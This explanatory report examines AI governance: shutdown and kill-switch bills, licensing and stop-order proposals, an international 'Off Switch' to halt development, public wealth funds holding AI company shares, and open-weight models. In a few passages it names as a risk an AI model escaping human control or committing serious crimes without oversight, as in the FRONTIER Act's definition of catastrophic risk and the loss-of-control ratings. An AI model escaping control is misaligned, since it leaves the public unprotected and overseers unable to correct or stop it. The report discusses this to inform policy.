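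The European Union kept a version of the duty. Druzin and colleagues cite Article 14 of its AI Act, which requires a way to safely deactivate "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it. A different article lets the European Commission ask developers of the most capable general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them.

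The idea returned to the United States in July 2026, when Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies. Throttling would help where a complete shutdown might itself hurt people, for example by letting a hospital keep a reduced service.

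Senator John Kennedy planned a kill switch bill of his own in September. Senators did not expect it or the other AI bills then under discussion to advance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. California's legislators returned to the subject on 7 December, introducing a package that would require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

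### Who could block or slow a model

Three broader bills were before Congress by then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out proposals in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

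| Proposal | Power to block | Power to slow | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | No rule aimed at pace | House bill, revised since July |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | No rule aimed at pace | Senate bill, announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, if release seems unacceptably dangerous | CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
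| Anthropic's draft | Government, by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | None reported | Leaked; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
| Amodei's proposals | Government could block risky training | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Essay, not a bill |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets out a stop order in detail. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private evaluator. An evaluator that found such a risk to be imminent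 would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and need only a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and need a full written finding, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

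Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. This requirement matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. That admission would probably not have proved an imminent catastrophe, so a stop order of the July FRONTIER type might have failed. A licensing body could have kept Astra off the market until OpenAI produced better evidence.

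Even a good test leaves much doubt about whether a flagged model is dangerous. Suppose five in every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the safe ones. On average it flags 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. An official who must prove danger cannot rely on that test alone. A licensing body could hold back all 14, but that would delay nine or ten safe models to catch four or five dangerous ones.

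Anthropic's draft would make intervention harder still, because officials would have to persuade a court before they could block anything. It would also override some state laws and let evaluators work without a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Amodei's own proposals, a month later, were stronger in some respects. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a longer version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out.

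Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even employees used them, and the models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also require a level of human oversight that would in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the bill as a minimum standard that states could build on.

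Most of these measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the standards would arrive in about July 2028.

Penalties have to be large to matter to companies of this size. Under the July FRONTIER text, a company that broke a stop order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than 6 percent of its daily revenue. Executives would probably worry more about criminal charges for wilful violations.

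The July text also gives officials too little room to adjust its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which they could raise but not lower. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and the new model would fall outside the law.

None of the three bills is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and just one Republican backs it. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the chances of a vote. But President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

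### Voluntary agreements

The White House has relied on companies' consent instead. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covered and whether companies could share them with other governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to put it into law.

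On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord will therefore take effect long before any bill does. But it is voluntary, so a company can leave without breaking the law, and auditors can report a dangerous model but cannot stop it.

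Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact does not exist yet. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so for now Britain has no new domestic law to offer other countries as an example.

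### Regulatory capture

Regulation can end up serving the companies it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase for Amodei's plan. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company might welcome a rule that drives out its competitors. If following a rule costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue will spend 40 percent of it on compliance, while one with $67 billion will spend about 0.03 percent.

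The July FRONTIER text would place more duties on larger developers. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending would have to hire an evaluator for continuous checks. These thresholds protect start-ups, but a small company with a dangerous model would face few checks before release.

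Capture can also happen when companies write the standards. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, not by AI companies. SB 53 would not meet the request for government-set standards, because developers write their own frameworks under it.

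Independent evaluators do not solve the problem if the developer chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments whose sellers paid for the ratings. The July FRONTIER text would require a licence for evaluators and a yearly report to Congress on their independence. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on the developer's fees, but they might still hope to work for the developer later.

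Safety advocates found Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. That is fair evidence for the critics and a reason for legislators not to copy a company's draft. But it is a poor argument for having no rules, because companies would then not need to influence a regulator at all.

### What competition law can reach

Breaking up or restraining the largest companies would target their power more directly. US agencies can ask a court to block a merger that may substantially lessen competition, and other jurisdictions have similar laws. These laws are harder to apply to partnerships. Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff as a merger in 2024, but cleared it. In 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger powers because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it.

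Exclusive contracts are a clearer target. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini chatbot. The government had sued almost five years earlier and had to prove that Google was unlawfully maintaining a monopoly in search. Proving dominance alone would not have been enough, because a company may lawfully win a whole market with a better product.

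The most drastic remedy would bar Amazon, Google and Microsoft from owning data centres while also building AI or holding large stakes in developers. This would end the conflict of interest when a cloud company supplies its own competitors. It would also cut developers off from their richest investors, which some developers might not survive. The judge in the Google case refused even to make the company sell its Chrome browser, so such a separation would probably need a new law.

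American competition law is weakest where the supply chain is most concentrated, because the leading firms there, such as ASML and TSMC, are foreign. An American authority can fine a foreign company that harms American customers or stop it from buying an American rival, but it cannot realistically split ASML in two, because the factories, staff and patents are under another government's protection. A court also could not create a second ASML by order. Governments that want more suppliers have to pay for new factories or negotiate with the countries that have them.

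Antitrust laws can get in the way of safety. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be illegally restricting supply. A joint pause of the kind Sam Altman raised with OpenAI's staff would therefore carry less legal risk if the government required it or granted an exemption.

### Competition with China

If a country restrains its own AI developers, foreign competitors may overtake them. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long the US government could restrain them without risking that lead.

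Some measures would reduce a country's lead more than others. Reporting rules would cause almost no delay. Holding back a release for a month of tests need not slow research, because the developer can keep working on the next model. A 90-day halt to development would use up half of a six-month lead. Amodei's waiting period could add as much as four to six months of delay a year if it applied to two models a year and nobody made progress in the meantime, though in practice other research would continue. The objection is therefore weak against most of the measures in the bills but strong against a long halt by one country.

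Some rules would also bind Chinese companies. The July FRONTIER text covers anyone doing business in the United States who trains a large enough model, wherever they are based. An American official could keep a Chinese company's model off the American market but could not stop the company from training it in Hangzhou.

A long halt would need China's agreement, and China would not necessarily refuse. Druzin and colleagues note that in March 2024, after meeting in Beijing, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of leading scientists, called for "decisive action" to avoid catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues also argue that states already have a legal duty to act, because the precautionary principle says a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a grave threat, and human rights law obliges states to protect life. This gives diplomats an argument, but lawyers dispute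 what the principle requires, and no international court could make China or the United States comply. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, does not specifically address human extinction.

### An international off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries build the means to halt AI development before agreeing that a halt is needed. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for restricting dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They expect a halt will eventually be necessary and might last decades, but they think even people who disagree should want the option.

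The technical part is largely finding and monitoring chips and protecting model weights. The legal part would give each government authority over the data centres on its territory, and a treaty would commit governments to use that authority together. Institutions would have to evaluate models, watch for violations, respond to emergencies and judge when development could safely resume. Barnett and Scher's paper lists about 400 research questions, including which computers would need monitoring once a halt began, but does not offer a finished design.

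Countries would accept such an agreement only if they could check on one another, and the size of training runs makes this easier. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second and might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days, and the servers would draw around 36 megawatts. The same run would take eight years on 1,000 chips. A secret project would therefore have to hide a building that uses as much electricity as a town, so inspectors could concentrate on large sites.

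A dictator could use the same powers. Whoever controlled the Off Switch would know where the world's chips were and could shut down rivals while continuing in secret. Barnett and Scher count a lasting authoritarian regime, which they call "bad lock-in", among the catastrophes they want to prevent. They respond by comparing a halt with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the government would race to gain sole control of advanced AI. A Light-Touch approach would leave companies mostly free, much as they were in 2025. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries would restrain one another by threatening to disrupt each other's projects.

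| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, and critics could fairly dispute them. The researchers claim that, compared with a Light-Touch approach, an Off Switch would greatly reduce the other dangers without making authoritarian rule more likely. They do not claim that it would make authoritarian rule less likely. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to escape human control would therefore see much less benefit in an Off Switch.

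A halt could also become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. If the computing needed for a given ability kept halving every year, the job that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 28 in ten years, few enough to fit in four servers. Inspectors could at first watch a few hundred large buildings, but would later have to look inside ordinary offices. A halt that also stopped research into more efficient training would delay this, but governments would have to police what scientists study and publish.

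## Could the public own a share of AI companies and their gains?

Besides regulating AI companies, a government could own part of them, which would give it a share of their profits and shareholder votes. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic all took an interest in giving the public a stake in AI, but their ideas were very different. Some of the proposals would give the public money but no added control over the companies, while Sanders wants the public to have both money and control.

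Several of the proposals rely on a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. Economists also call this a sovereign wealth fund.

### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders introduced the most far-reaching proposal on 18 June 2026. The US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax large AI companies in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury held half of the company's shares.

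To give the public a 50% stake, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue 100 million more. If the company was worth $50 billion, each share would fall from $500 to $250, because the same business would be split among twice as many shares. The company would lose no cash, staff or chips, so its existing shareholders would bear the whole cost.

To give the public a fraction *f* of a company with *N* shares, the company has to issue *N* × *f* / (1 − *f*) new ones. In this example, a half stake requires 100 million new shares, and a 5 percent stake requires only about 5.3 million. A company that paid too little would owe 60 percent, or 150 million new shares, which would give the Treasury a clear majority.

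The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, so founders could not keep control by giving it only non-voting shares. At Anthropic, the Treasury would get half of the class that elects most of the board, and the company's trust could no longer fill those seats alone.

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, including income from AI data centres, chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The fund would have been worth an estimated $7 trillion in June, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. This implies that the companies were worth about $14 trillion. Half of OpenAI, at its March valuation of $852 billion, and half of Anthropic, at its November value of $1.5 trillion, come to about $1.2 trillion. Most of the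 fund would therefore have to come from other companies, such as those that make chips or own data centres.

Many of those companies also have businesses outside AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) warn in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that it would be very hard to define an AI firm, or to work out how much of a firm's profit comes from AI. The Sanders bill avoids the need to divide up profits by requiring these companies to split. A business with AI and non-AI activities would have 90 days to separate them, and the non-AI part could not keep any shares in the AI part.

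Under the bill, Google would have to split its AI laboratory and AI data centres from its search engine, which uses both. For comparison, the telephone company AT&T took about two years to carry out its court-supervised break-up in the 1980s. The bill would not end the cloud companies' conflict of interest, because one company could still keep both data centres and model development.

The tax would also apply whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its employees. This would make raising money expensive. Suppose the company in the example, now with 200 million shares worth $250 each, needs $5 billion from new investors. For every share it sells them, it must give one to the Treasury, so it would have to sell about 22 million shares at $225 and give the Treasury another 22 million.

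The company would then be worth $55 billion, and the Treasury's half would have grown from $25 billion to $27.5 billion. The original private shareholders would have lost $2.5 billion, although the new money might earn some of that back. Developers that depend on investors to pay for chips would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead or to grow more slowly. Sanders might welcome slower growth, because he says the public must be able to slow AI down.

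### What the fund could pay

The bill would allow yearly spending of 5 percent of the fund's average value, minus running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million Americans. Congress would still have to approve the spending each year, and could use some of it for health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

The source of the cash is less clear. The fund would receive shares, and under the bill no payment may require it to sell them. Dividends are the obvious source, but half of every dividend would go to the other shareholders. For the fund to pay out $350 billion from dividends alone, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, more than the roughly $630 billion that all S&P 500 companies paid in 2024.

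| Dividends as a share of company value | Total dividends | The fund's half | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $140 billion | $70 billion | about $200 |
| 2% | $280 billion | $140 billion | about $410 |
| 5% | $700 billion | $350 billion | about $1,020 |

Fast-growing technology companies often pay dividends of 1 percent or less, because they invest the money instead. The commission that runs the fund could sell shares to make up the difference. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year to make larger payments, the public's stake would fall from 50 percent to 47.5 after one year and to about 30 after ten, which would reduce the public's later income and control.

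A company might try to avoid paying the fund by spending its profits on buying back its own shares. The cash would go to the private shareholders who sold, and the fund would get none unless it sold too. But if the company bought back 10 million of the 100 million private shares, the Treasury would own 100 million of the remaining 190 million shares, raising its stake from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

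Alaska shows how much such payments can vary. The state invests part of its oil income in the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid residents a dividend for decades. The U.S. Senate bill lists payments per person of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

Markets are only part of the reason. The 2022 payment included extra help with energy costs. Alaska's supreme court also confirmed in 2017 that legislators have to approve the dividend each year, and they weigh it against schools and other services. Americans would depend on Congress in the same way.

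Sanders's fund would probably be less stable than Alaska's because it would hold only AI companies. Alaska's fund spreads its money across many industries and countries so that it can outlast the oil. After the internet boom ended in 2000, the Nasdaq index, made up largely of technology companies, lost 78 percent of its value. A similar fall would cut the yearly payment from $1,020 to about $225. Alaska softens the effect of such falls by basing the amount it can withdraw on the fund's average value over five years, whereas the bill would use a one-year average.

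Even the full payment would be far too little to live on. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion a year. A fund paying out 5 percent a year would need over $100 trillion to cover that. Sanders's office expects his proposed fund to support a decent standard of living only eventually, if AI companies keep growing as fast as many analysts predict.

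### What half of the votes could do

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares, which would carry exactly half of the votes. If every shareholder voted, the commission could defeat any proposal that needed a majority, because a tie fails, but it would need other shareholders' support to pass one. Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the company's charter usually needs a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, so the commission could block either but could not approve either alone.

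The commission might do better in elections for directors, where the outcome usually depends on the votes cast. If it voted its 100 million shares and private investors voted only 80 million of theirs, it would have 56 percent of the votes cast and could choose every director up for election. If everybody voted and the result was a tie, the existing directors would normally stay.

Directors or managers, not shareholders, decide whether to train or release a model, so the commission would influence those decisions mainly through the directors it chose. If those directors held half of a board's seats, they could block a training run that needed the board's approval. But they would need another director's vote to order managers to halt a run already under way or stop a dangerous model, because an evenly split board cannot give such an order.

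The commission's directors would have unusual freedom to put safety first. The bill would let them pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency even at shareholders' expense, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. But it does not rank those goals, so the directors would have to choose if a pause protected the public and put the company's finances at risk.

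Even with a half stake in every leading developer, the commission probably couldn't arrange a joint pause, because the bill forbids it to use its votes to coordinate the competitive behaviour of rival companies. That rule would stop it from fixing prices across the industry, but probably also from telling OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models together. As written, the bill would let the commission press each company separately to slow down, but the government would need other powers to slow them all at once. Sanders could solve this by adding an exception for safety.

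Who controls the commission also matters. The president would nominate its members, subject to Senate approval, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but the bill would require the leaders to consult the other party's senior committee member on only five of the seven. When one party controls both chambers, as Democrats will from January 2027, its leaders would write every list.

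The commission's members would serve five-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That may be weak protection, because Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 even though the law protecting them used the same wording. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so people could see how it was using their shares.

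### Smaller stakes and deals with the White House

OpenAI had proposed a fund of its own two months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates the company's policy document to 6 April. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains the company's reasoning that as machines create more of the value, wealth goes to their owners, so more people should be owners. OpenAI's "Public Wealth Fund" would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI produces. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

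The Sanders bill cites this proposal as evidence that industry leaders support giving the public "a seat at the table". This overstates the quoted passage, which offers a share of economic growth but no votes. Sam Altman did seek a private meeting with Sanders soon after the senator announced his plan, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported.

Trump became interested at about the same time. On 5 June he told reporters that the government could make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A few days later he predicted that "the public will become very rich" if AI companies gave something back (Fortune, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for this, although Trump's administration had already taken stakes in Intel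 and IBM.

A government can own shares in a company and have almost no control over it. When the US government bought about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the existing directors on most matters.

In July the talks became more specific. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same proportion of its shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $124 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year, each person would get about $6 a year from OpenAI's shares.

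Including more companies would raise the payment. Adding 5 percent of Anthropic, at its November value, would bring it to about $17. The money could grow a lot if AI companies grow, but a 5 percent stake would rarely decide a shareholder vote.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, or into another vehicle for American households. Anthropic put shares worth roughly $70 billion at the November offer price into its own public-benefit fund. This was close to the proportion Altman had suggested, but Anthropic set the terms of the gift itself.

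The Sanders bill has not become law and will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless somebody reintroduces it. Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (October 2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation and called it bad policy, partly because Silicon Valley companies are so different from the industries that finance funds in Norway and Alaska.

### Taxes, accounts and the windfall clause

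The government already takes part of a company's profits through tax, which Dynan and colleagues compare to owning an implicit stake. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a company with $10 billion in profit pays $2.1 billion in tax and could distribute the other $7.9 billion to shareholders. If it did, and the public owned half the company, the public would receive another $3.95 billion, for a total of $6.05 billion. A corporate tax of 60.5 percent would raise the same amount but wouldn't give the government voting shares.

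A tax and a public stake can still have different effects. Companies owe tax on profits whether or not they pay dividends, so a tax can raise money sooner. But Dynan and colleagues argue that companies find it harder to avoid paying their owners than to avoid paying tax, since they usually avoid tax to leave more for their owners. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while giving up a public stake might meet more political and legal resistance. People may also see a dividend as something they have earned and a tax-funded benefit as redistribution.

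Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested taxes before Sanders introduced his bill. In a January essay, cited in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), he told billionaires that if they did not support a good tax on AI wealth, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed income support for much of the workforce if AI permanently reduces demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) could pay for it.

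Amodei expects fast economic growth to provide the tax revenue. Dynan and colleagues' estimates suggest that growth alone would provide less than people might hope. In their most disruptive scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by an extra percentage point, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 15 percent on that income, compared with an average of 25.9 percent on those households' overall income. After 30 years, federal debt would be lower by 49 percent of the country's yearly output. If the extra income came from both wages and capital, debt would be lower by 94 percent of yearly output. The case for raising taxes on capital, as Amodei suggests, is therefore stronger if AI takes over much of the work.

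Korinek and Lockwood (2026) think the best thing to tax may change over time. At first, people might earn less from work but still account for most consumption, so a government could tax what they spend. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption, and a tax on people's spending would not cover that use.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it would widen access to investment accounts like Trump Accounts, which can now hold only index funds, and let them hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance. It would consider basic income, sovereign wealth funds or other ways of sharing company ownership only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

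If the government waits, AI's owners might become powerful enough to prevent any sharing. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a government could buy a modest number of shares now and expand the programme if necessary. Congress could also pass a law that starts purchases automatically once capital's share of national income exceeds a set level. That would respond to growing concentration of wealth even if most people still had jobs.

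Individual accounts would give people money of their own, but little control over the companies. If a fund manager holds the shares, the manager usually casts the votes. If people hold the shares themselves, each will have too few to influence a company, and some will sell at a bad time. A law could restrict sales until retirement, but the accounts would then feel less like property.

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, a company's advance promise to share any extraordinary profits. If the promise applied once annual profits reached 1 percent of the world's economic output, a company would now have to earn about $1.2 trillion in a year to trigger it. That is more than seven times the $161 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco earned in 2022, one of the largest annual profits on record.

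If a clause took 20 percent of profits above that level, a company earning $1.5 trillion would owe $60 billion, or about $7 for each person in the world. A company earning $1 trillion would owe nothing. Companies might sign because payment seems so unlikely. They might also want to get out of the promise once it became expensive, so the clause would need to be a binding contract. OpenAI, for example, dropped its profit cap in 2025.

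| Proposal | Share of the money | Share of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of all dividends and of any rise in value | Half of the votes, plus directors |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A stake for every citizen | Not part of the stated aim |
| Altman's 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent of the votes at most |
| Trump's "partnership" | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Amodei's taxes | Depends on the rate | None |
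| Capital accounts | Returns on the shares in each account | Little or none |
| Windfall clause | Part of any profit above a very high threshold | None |

### Whether an owner would still regulate

A government that earns money from AI companies has a reason not to restrain them. If a long pause lowered the value of the companies in Sanders's fund by 20 percent, the fund would lose $1.4 trillion. The yearly payment would fall by about $200 per person, and people would complain to their politicians.

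The July talks show how the two roles can mix. Axios reported that while OpenAI was discussing a stake with the administration, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Even if neither side intended a bargain, the public could not easily tell whether a favourable decision was based on good safety tests or on the value of the shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation.

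A government can still regulate a company it partly owns. Norway's government owns 67 percent of the oil company Equinor, and Norway has taxed carbon emissions from offshore oil production since 1991. But it has also continued to open new areas to drilling. Governments that own no shares have a milder conflict of interest, since they collect taxes from AI companies and want the jobs. A larger stake increases the temptation to regulate lightly, so Altman's version would create less of a conflict than Sanders's, but it would also give the public almost no power over the company.

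Some people fear the opposite, that politicians would interfere too much. A president who influenced half the votes in every major AI company might press the companies to make their AI favour the government in its answers or to help the government watch its critics. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that both need checks. For people worried about political interference, Dynan and colleagues describe the option of passive funds, which collect returns without trying to steer companies, but they add that the rules keeping a fund passive might weaken over time.

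In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that opponents of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends". If those dividends include a say in company decisions, a passive fund could hardly provide them. People who want public control have to accept some political influence, and can only try to keep any one politician from having too much of it.

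### Companies that move or lose money, and people abroad

A company facing a 50 percent tax on its shares might move abroad. The Sanders bill would treat a foreign company that takes over an American AI business as American for tax purposes if the business's former owners held most of the foreign company's shares. The same would apply if the foreign company's managers worked mainly in the United States and it had significant business there. The bill would exempt a company with substantial operations in its new home country, so a company might still avoid the tax by moving enough of its staff and data centres there.

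The bill could not stop a researcher from founding the next developer in London or Singapore. A start-up would also have a reason to keep its revenue below the $200 million threshold, since its shareholders could lose half of the company if it earned one dollar more. A tax that rose gradually would avoid this problem. Opponents would probably also argue in court that taking half of a company's shares is a seizure of property that requires compensation under the Constitution.

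AI companies that make no profit have nothing to distribute. Sanders's office replies that if the companies' value fell, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is true in the sense that the Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares. But if Congress had come to rely on the fund for health care, it would have to find the money elsewhere or cut the service.

The bill would prohibit the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. Congress could still use other money for a rescue, and would be under more pressure to do so if every voter expected a cheque from the industry. Dynan and colleagues consider having the government buy shares with borrowed money. This would be riskier for taxpayers, because the government would still owe the debt if the shares became worthless.

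People in other countries would get nothing from Sanders's fund, even though the bill bases the public's claim to a share on AI companies having built their models from the collective knowledge of humanity. Divided among more than eight billion people, the yearly $350 billion would come to about $43 each. American legislators have little reason to vote for sharing the money worldwide. Other governments could tax AI companies' local sales, but a poor country with few paying customers would raise little. A windfall clause could send money to such countries without an act of Congress, if a company agreed to sign one and its profits ever became large enough.

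## Would open and publicly built models spread control, and could they be recalled?

If the public owned shares in an AI company, the company would still run the models on its own servers. Control would spread further if developers published their models' weights or public institutions built their own models. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model.

### What publishing the weights gives other people

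A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer decide who uses it. A hospital group could run the model on its own machines, keep patients' records in the building and stay with the same version for years. If the developer raises the price of its own service, customers can pay another company to host the same model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output in August 2026, which gave its customers a reason to consider other hosts.

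People who have a model's weights can also study and change it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on their phones.

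Building the next model takes training data, skilled staff and a great many chips, which open weights do not provide. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Open weights therefore spread control over existing models, but the developers still decide what the next model can do and whether to publish it.

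Running a model costs money too. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing, which 27 percent mentioned. The strongest open models need several servers. On an index that combines many tests, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one graphics chip was 23 points below.

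### How much people use open models, and how far they trail

Chinese models accounted for 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, twice the American share of 33 percent. Akimitsu attributes the Chinese share mostly to open-weight models, and warns that one platform does not capture all AI use. OpenRouter serves software developers, and cheap models suit jobs that process a lot of text.

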